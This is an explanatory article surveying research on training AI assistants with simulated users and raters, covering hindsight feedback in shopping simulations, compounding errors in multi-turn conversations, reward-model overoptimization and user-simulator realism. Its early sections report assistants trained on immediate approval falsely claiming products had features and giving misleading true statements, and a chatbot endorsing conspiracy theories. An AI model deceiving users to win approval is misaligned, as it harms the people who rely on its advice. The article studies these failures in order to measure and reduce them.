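Customers of the first assistant were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the judge throughout, so these figures describe training on simulated approval. To check the simulation, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. However, majority votes don't show the kind of individual disagreement that PRISM found.

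They then tested two finished assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific, half using each. Each participant handled one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about the required feature and the price, receiving replies generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

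| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. The study took about five minutes, and nobody bought a real product. The researchers also chose the customer's requirement and revealed the one fact that determined whether the purchase met it. Real purchases can disappoint in ways that take longer to notice and are harder to trace to the advice.

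In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on immediate satisfaction changed what a Llama-3-8B assistant claimed about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also asked the model about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and used its answer probabilities to estimate its beliefs. They concluded that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims no longer tracked its beliefs. True but misleading statements also became more harmful, with the associated loss of benefit growing from 0.49 to 0.89. The percentages are a poor guide to how often commercial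 assistants mislead people, because the scenarios made a false claim about the cheapest product especially rewarding.

Advice can also please people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions didn't differ between the groups. The shoppers in *RLHS* were easier to mislead because they could learn about the products only from the assistant.

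### The cliff road

Raters have to predict the model's behaviour as well as the customer's. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a flawless driver, but a car trained on that preference may copy the route imperfectly, or make a mistake later, and go over the edge. A rater who chooses the short road because they expect perfect driving can therefore produce a worse driver. If the rater expects too little, a capable car would take a needless detour.

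Similarly, an airline's assistant can cancel the old flight before booking the new one, or book first and cancel afterwards. Cancelling first may be simpler when nothing goes wrong, but if the booking then fails, the customer has no flight.

In Dandekar and colleagues' preference formula, the rater judges each action by how well things would go if the model then behaved as the rater imagines. The rater's most useful belief about the model's behavior is one that leads to the best model training can produce from the available comparisons, though that model may be far from perfect. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained model's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce that reward by up to 10. The proof covers a simple case in which raters compare single steps without making random mistakes and the trained model's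 behavior matches every preference.

A test of the idea used simulated raters and a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, raters who assumed this produced an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who assumed half its moves were random. When half the moves were random, the correct assumption produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for assuming no random moves. But when 10% of the moves were random, the correct assumption did worse, producing 1.47 compared with 3.11 for assuming none.

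Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and a third group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests developers could improve ratings by showing raters what the current model gets wrong.

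Hindsight could help here too if the simulation included the model's own later mistakes. The shopping simulations end with the customer's purchase, so the assistant can't make any mistakes afterward.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model is still safer than a rater's expectations, because the assistant's message can't influence the world model's errors. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. This removes the reward for talking up a product, but the errors still affect what the assistant learns. Suppose the simulated airline customers always check the departure time. None of them will discover on Thursday night that the flight leaves at 7 a.m., so training won't reward the assistant for making the time more prominent. Training can exploit errors in simulated people much as it exploits errors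 in a reward model.

Using the assistant's own model as the weaker world model in the experiment reduced the benefit by only 0.06. That is encouraging, but outcomes in the shop are easy to predict because a product table lists most of the relevant facts. It is much harder to predict whether a message will repair a friendship.

Even an accurate simulation can show the rater too little. In another of the paper's cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought it and would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that B was $180 cheaper. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper option, but outside a simulated shop there is rarely a complete list of what the person could have done instead.

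Hindsight comparisons still don't record how much was at stake, which matters most for rare disasters. Some advice might turn out slightly better than the alternative 99 times in 100 and ruin the person the other time. If each comparison shows one simulated outcome, raters will prefer the risky advice 99% of the time. They would need to see the whole range of outcomes at once, or give scores that reflect how severe each outcome is.

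A simulation may also add little to what a judge could already predict. *Augur* (2026) reports a test in which four language models gave verdicts on 50 decisions, with and without a simulation of how people would react. The average gain fell short of the six percentage points the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for success. The simulation helped most with the cases the models found hardest. The researchers tested only verdicts and did not train models on the results, but the test suggests saving hindsight for advice whose effects are hard to foresee.

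### Harms that take months

Capturing slow harms requires a much longer simulation. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99. After 30 days of hindsight, 73% of the weight in the formula for U is still in the future, and it takes about a year to bring that below 3%. A simulator would have to predict a year of someone's life, including the influences on it other than the AI's answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex processes with many stages, and their experiments don't attempt to simulate a year.

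Real conversations give some idea of what such a simulator would have to include. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.018% of them showed signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say they regretted it. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they treat the figure as a probable minimum.

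In another 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they would probably have given the advice another good rating even after the consequences had arrived.

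## Why can a small error about people grow as an interaction goes on?

When an assistant misjudges a user, the user's next message may be unlike anything in the assistant's training, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers worked out how such errors add up long before chat assistants became common, while studying machines that learn by copying an expert.

### Copying a driver

Imitation learning trains a program on recordings of what an expert did in each situation. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. A competent player spends little time at the edge of the track, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back from there. A learner that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the edge, where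 it has had little practice, and is then likely to steer wrong again.

Most machine-learning theory assumes that the situations in training and in use come from the same source. The kart breaks this assumption because its steering determines which situations it encounters next. Such a mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift.

An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell limits how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert visits. Then

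learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The number of steps, T, is squared in T²ε because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate (ε) of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the learner could in principle fail at every step. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the learner would make about one mistake in those 100 steps.

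The actual error can be a sizeable fraction of that limit. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. If the error rate in training was 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions.

The growth is much slower if mistakes are easy to recover from. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The limit is then

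learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + u × T × ε

If the expert could always get the kart back to the middle of the track at a cost of 3, the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most 3 instead of 100. But ε in this formula is a different error rate, measured in the situations the learner itself gets into, so a learner that has only watched good driving may not have a low ε.

To keep small errors from growing, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The current learner plays, an expert gives the right action for each situation that came up, and the researchers add these answers to the data and train a new learner. After several rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Both games respond to a bad move during training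 exactly as they will later. Training for conversation may not reproduce how people will respond unless real people take part in it.

### From steps to turns

Wang and colleagues, whose tutoring example appeared earlier, apply this reasoning to dialogue. They derive one bound for a model trained on fixed conversation histories and another for a model trained with a simulated user. Both bounds use a distance between two sets of probabilities, calculated by summing the differences over all possible outcomes.

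In the invented example of the 7 a.m. offer, 50% of customers asked for a later flight and 30% accepted happily. Suppose a simulator uses 49% and 31% and gets the other reactions right. Two figures are off by 0.01 each, so the distance is 0.02. This means that one simulated customer in a hundred accepts the offer when they should have asked for a later flight.

The bound for fixed histories compares a newly trained model with the model (or person) whose replies are in the recorded conversations. A conversation has H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and each turn brings a reward between −R_max and R_max. Let ε_t be the average distance between the two models' replies at turn t, given the same recorded history, and let Δ_t be the distance between the sets of histories that the two models have produced by then. The derivation goes as follows:

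1. Both models start from the same openings, so Δ₀ = 0.
2. At turn t, the conversations can differ because the histories already differed or because the models reply differently to the same history. The distance after the reply is therefore at most Δ_t + ε_t.
3. The user then reacts. The same users talk to both models, and applying the same rule to two sets of conversations can't move them further apart. So Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + ε_t.
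4. Repeating this from the start gives Δ_t ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ... + ε_{t−1}.
5. The average reward at turn t can differ by at most R_max × (Δ_t + ε_t), which is at most R_max × (ε₀ + ... + ε_t).

It remains to add up the turns. The opening error ε₀ affects all H of them, ε₁ affects H − 1, and the last error affects only one. The total is

difference in total reward ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × ε_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

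For the other bound, Wang and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the user. Let δ_t be the average distance between how real and simulated users react at turn t, measured on the conversations the model has with real people. The model now replies in the same way to any given history, but the reactions differ, so each turn adds δ_t to the distance. The rest of the argument is the same:

difference between real and simulated reward ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

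With an error of 0.02 at every turn, a ten-turn conversation gives 0.02 × (10 + 9 + ... + 1) = 0.02 × 55 = 1.1.

| Turns | Limit when errors carry forward | Limit if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 R_max | 0.2 R_max |
| 20 | 4.2 R_max | 0.4 R_max |

Doubling the length almost quadruples the limit. The possible range of the total reward only doubles, from 20 R_max to 40 R_max, so the limit rises from 5.5% to 10.5% of that range. Errors at the start matter most. In a ten-turn conversation, an error about how people react to the first reply gets ten times the weight of the same error at the end.

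These are worst-case limits, reached only if every conversation that goes off course drops from the best possible reward to the worst and stays there until the end. They also grow with the square of the length only if a reward is counted at every turn. Wang and colleagues' training experiments reward only the final result, so step 5 applies just once and the limit becomes R_max × (ε₀ + ... + ε_{H−1}), or 0.2 R_max for ten turns and 0.4 R_max for twenty. Errors still accumulate, since an error at the last turn alone would contribute only 0.02 R_max, but the limit grows in proportion to the length.

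A user who corrects mistakes can also stop the growth. If users put half of the stray conversations back on course at each turn, so that the earlier mistake has no further effect, then Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t / 2 + 0.02, and the distance never rises above 0.04. The limit falls to about 0.5 R_max for ten turns and 1.1 R_max for twenty. A customer who writes "not before noon" corrects the airline's assistant in this way, while one who assumes that 7 a.m. is the only flight leaves the mistake in place.

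In real language, the distances will often be far larger than 0.02, because people can word the same reaction in countless ways and the measure counts every difference in wording. At 0.5 per turn, the limit for ten turns would be 27.5 R_max, even though two totals can never differ by more than 20 R_max. The bounds help explain how errors about people can build up, but they are little use for predicting the damage in a real product.

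### A judge that goes out of date

The simulator bound applies to a model that stays the same. Training changes the model and therefore its conversations, so a simulator that was accurate for the old conversations may be wrong about the new ones. Reward models have the same problem, even when each conversation is a single answer.

People compare answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training continues, the model's answers look less like the ones people compared. Eventually the scores keep rising, but the quality people would see in the answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

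Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this growing error as another case of distribution shift. They point out that even unlimited comparisons of the AI model's old answers wouldn't generally solve it, because a reward model can't reproduce human judgement perfectly and the standard method fits it to be accurate on those old answers.

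Asking people to compare fresh answers would help but is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those the current model would be likely to produce. For a comparison between answers A and B, the weight is

(current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B)

If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison between them gets a weight of six. They refit the reward model with these weights, continue the reinforcement learning, and repeat. They also change the drift penalty to measure drift from the latest model instead of the original, because the new reward model should be accurate near the latest model.

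In the main test, small models summarized posts, and a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of people. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting. For Qwen 2.5, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The improvement on a chatbot task was smaller, about three or four percentage points.

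Only part of this came from the reweighting. In a separate run, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the drift penalty raised that to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the gain didn't require a better reward model. The reweighting was also very weak. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the fit, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that should have counted a million times as much then counted at most about 1.4% more.

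As with groups missing from the data, reweighting can't help if the policy has moved to a style of answer that people never compared.

### Cooking with a stranger

The theory leaves open how much harm a wrong model of people does in practice. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

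Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, is a common way to train game-playing agents and has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. In those games, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to make the best move may rely on that move, and both players lose if the partner does something else.

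Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. They removed very short and very poor games, which left 76, each about 1,200 time steps long.

| Kitchen | The difficulty | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Players have to get past each other on a loop | 16 |
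| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around | 15 |

The researchers trained one model of human play on half of the games and another on the other half. They used the first as a practice partner for a new agent and the second as a stand-in for people in testing. For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another. These agents scored very well when paired with agents trained the same way, but much worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better with it.

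Then 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against self-play (p = 0.01) and against population-based training (p < 0.01). In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and a human partner scored higher than two people playing together.

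The self-play agents' failures show how one wrong assumption about a partner can hurt a team repeatedly. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, though nobody was making any there. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave in.

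The advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. Someone who noticed that an agent always left by the same route could learn to keep out of its way. The simulated human never learned this, so the same collision could keep happening.

A separate test with planning agents came closest to the worst case in the theory. These agents planned their moves using a model of their partner. They did well with an exact model, but with the model trained on the other half of the human games, they often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had made both players choose their moves without randomness, so neither player broke the loop. In the other experiments, the human models made a random move after being stuck for three time steps,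 which was usually enough to break it.

The result with real people also depends on which people are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games that were broken or in which the person wasn't trying to cooperate. Some participants mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would confuse it. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense in a study of teamwork, but real products also have users who test their limits.

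### Varied partners and human habits

The human models were less predictable than a self-play partner, so agents trained with them had to cope with more situations. This variety, rather than any likeness to people, may be why practising with a human model helps. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should have had the same benefit but didn't. However, their population contained only three agents, all with the same network design.

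Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested variety more fairly in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), also using Overcooked. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains many self-play agents from different random starting points, so they settle on different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise. It also keeps earlier versions of each agent, which are slower and clumsier. A final agent then learns to work with the whole collection. With human partners, it scored higher than agents trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a learned model of human play, and participants preferred playing with it.

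So an agent can become a better partner for people without any data about people, as long as its practice partners are varied enough. This fits the simulator bound only loosely, because none of the practice partners played like a person. The final agent did well by learning not to depend on any one kind of partner.

Variety is less likely to be enough when there are too many possible habits to cover. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from others. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned, by playing with each other, to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this code, and an agent could invent any number of others that work equally well.

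Hu, Wu and colleagues addressed this in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). They first train a model to imitate recorded human games, then look for better moves without straying far from it. The idea is to choose each move with a probability proportional to

(probability that a person would make the move) × exp(estimated value of the move / λ)

The larger λ is, the more closely the agent keeps to human habits instead of pursuing points. The drift penalty in RLHF involves the same trade-off, but here the starting point is a model of how people play. A move that no person would make stays unlikely unless its estimated value is very high, and this discourages the agent from developing private codes.

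They applied this idea when building the model of human players, when training an agent to partner with that model, and during play. In one-off games with a varied group of people, the agent did better than human experts did with the same group. In another experiment, experts played repeatedly with this regularized agent and with one trained more simply to partner with an imitation of people, and the regularized agent scored higher.

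Both approaches had the advantage of a fixed set of moves and an agreed score. A person using a chat assistant can write anything, and often hasn't yet said what would count as success.

### When the request comes in pieces

People often start with a vague request and fill in the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how language models handle this by splitting up 600 tasks that normally come as one complete instruction. In one task, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

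The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece of information per turn, whichever best fitted the conversation. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They ran each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording of the instructions didn't cause the drop.

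The models mainly became less consistent. Their scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. Turning off the randomness in how the models choose words made them much more consistent in single-message tasks but helped much less in conversations. A small difference in an early reply could still lead to a different conversation and a different result.

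Laban and Hayashi's explanation closely resembles the kart drifting off the track. The models tended to offer a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with guesses. They then relied on that answer when new information arrived, even if it contradicted the guesses. To test whether repeating the information would help, the researchers had the simulated user restate the earlier pieces, either at every turn or in one final message. These are the averages for two models on four of the tasks:

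| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got the same list without the preceding conversation.

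But the damage didn't keep growing with the number of turns. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with just two, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If errors had compounded, performance would have declined steadily as the number of pieces grew. Most of the harm seems to have come from the first premature answer.

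### Does the model's own history cause the loss?

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of earlier replies directly. The researchers ran the same kind of conversation with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Then they replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

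Breaking up the instructions had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the models' earlier replies raised scores by only 0.027 on average, though it should have restored most of the loss if those replies were the main problem. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 for calling software functions but fell by 0.133 for writing code, where earlier drafts can be useful. On tasks with a clear right answer, erasing the replies turned about half of the failed conversations into successes and about 15% of the successful ones into failures.

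Li and colleagues also erased one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Some of these improvements will be luck, because there were several replies to try in each conversation. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest cases twice more, only 72% gave the same kind of result every time. Still, a single early reply can evidently decide how a conversation ends, although most replies made no difference. The method can't include one important part of the loop, because the user's messages stay the same even where a real customer would have responded differently to a better reply.

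In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place more of the blame on how models interpret users. They note that when the assistant makes a wrong assumption, the simulated user doesn't object but supplies the next piece of information, which the assistant may take as a sign that its last answer was fine. GPT-5.2 averaged over 90% with complete instructions but 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces.

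The proposed remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant receives only that request. The mediator follows a few written rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions behind them. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 53.6% to 73.9%. Giving GPT-4o-mini a tool for remembering facts from the conversation instead raised its average only to 56.5%, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

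Liu and colleagues go further and argue that better models can't close the gap, because what the user leaves out isn't in the conversation. Their own experiment counts against this, since the simulated user revealed every piece by the end and the mediator recovered more than half of the loss from the same messages. A model that reads conversations better should be able to do the same.

### Newer models

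Results since then show some progress, mostly in programming. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Li and colleagues' test of five models, Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest loss, so a model that does well on a fully stated task may not do as well on the same task in conversation.

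*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points across eight models tested on code, databases, software functions and mathematics. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were exceptions in programming, where they stayed at 85% or above in every kind of conversation tested. The researchers suggest this may be due to developers' recent work on coding assistants. If so, the weakness comes at least partly from how models are trained, and more training on real exchanges could reduce it in other areas.

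The same tests included users who proposed changing the task partway through. Accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user went through with the change, and by 8.1 points when the user decided against it, even though the task was then the same as at the start. Putting everything in one message caused almost the same losses, 5.7 and 7.5 points, so this difficulty doesn't need several turns to develop. An airline customer who asks about Saturday and then says to keep Friday could confuse an assistant in a single message.

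## How do real people differ from the users that models are tested on?

Many tests of conversation use a second language model to play the user. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, this simulated user supplied the next piece of information even when the assistant had just made a wrong guess. A real user might have complained or left. Researchers can find out how much such differences matter by running the same test with simulated users and with people.

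### Putting people into a benchmark

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, which are models that can look things up and change records as well as talk. Each task includes instructions for the customer (for example, to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle), a database of bookings or orders, and company rules for the agent. Normally a language model reads the instructions and plays the customer. At the end, a program passes the agent if the database matches the expected result.

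Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific and gave them the instructions. Three separate groups each worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models told to act as the customer, and four had extra training in imitating users or human conversation. The people and the models had the same instructions, so any differences came from how they used the information.

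Four measures compare the customers' behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages;
- information pattern, such as how much the customer writes at the start and how many order numbers or email addresses each message contains;
- clarification, such as how often the customer expresses doubt or asks a question;
- error reaction, such as how often the customer sounds frustrated, accuses the agent or tries another approach.

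Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used words like "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of their messages, while GPT-4o used them in 49.0%.

In one task, a person played a customer returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again, and later the person wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

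In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation. The person pointed this out and gave another number. When the agent later asked for confirmation, the person answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice, which gave the agent little help in finding the right booking. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent said that a reservation was for Seattle to Dallas, not New York to Chicago. GPT-4o apologized for not knowing the right number, then told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle booking anyway.

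Zhou and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but the overall counts show a similar difference. GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers based the counts on lists of words and phrases and didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake, so the counts show that people and simulators differ in tone and persistence, but not exactly how each responds to an error.

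The simulators also differed from one another. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. In one exchange about luggage, it wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages. It sometimes took the wrong role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

### How the index works

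To score a simulator on one kind of behaviour, Zhou and colleagues compare its rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the two rates are equal. For very short messages, GPT-4o's rate is 1.0% and the human rate is 29.0%, so the score is 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7. The score for politeness is about 48. Each of the four behavioural measures is the average of the scores in one of the four groups.

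A fifth measure, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, calculate the gap between the two success rates in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of tasks. An error of 0.10 means that the success rates differ by ten percentage points on average.

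The last measure compares language models' ratings of the agent with people's. After each conversation, participants rated the agent on things like efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. The score falls as the average difference between the models' ratings and people's grows. The User-Sim Index is the unweighted average of all six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The column for people shows how well the human groups agreed with one another.

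| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

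DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. It fell short most in communication style, which may not matter much if an agent handles "please return it" and "return it" equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure for outcomes but was among the least human in its behaviour. A simulator can therefore produce realistic success rates without realistic conversations. Such a simulator may be good enough to estimate how often an agent will succeed, but an agent trained with it would get little practice with blunt or incomplete messages.

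More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on the index, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. General ability tended to go with a higher score only among OpenAI's models. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to be clear and helpful, while customers are often unclear and unhelpful.

Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might improve the results.

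### Easier customers, higher scores

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations when the customers were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations, and worse with all four specially trained simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to the specially trained models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism, and those models' low index scores support that view.

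*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulator trained on human conversations, reports a wider gap. A GPT-5.5 agent's success rate on τ-bench was 63.6% with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer. Two small Qwen models without special training made the task harder than people did, with success rates of 47.6% and 48.7%.

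The human figure is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the roughly 20-point gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. Using GPT-5.2 with both the human and simulated users avoids this problem and gives a gap of up to 14 points. That gap is still uncertain, because with 495 conversations, chance alone could move the human figure by about four points in either direction.

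Inflated scores do less harm when they are used only to compare agents. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. But an agent that is especially good at drawing out missing information would lose its advantage with customers who volunteer everything. Zhou and colleagues tested people with only one agent, so we can't tell from their results how often this changes a ranking. They recommend checking rankings with people on a smaller set of tasks.

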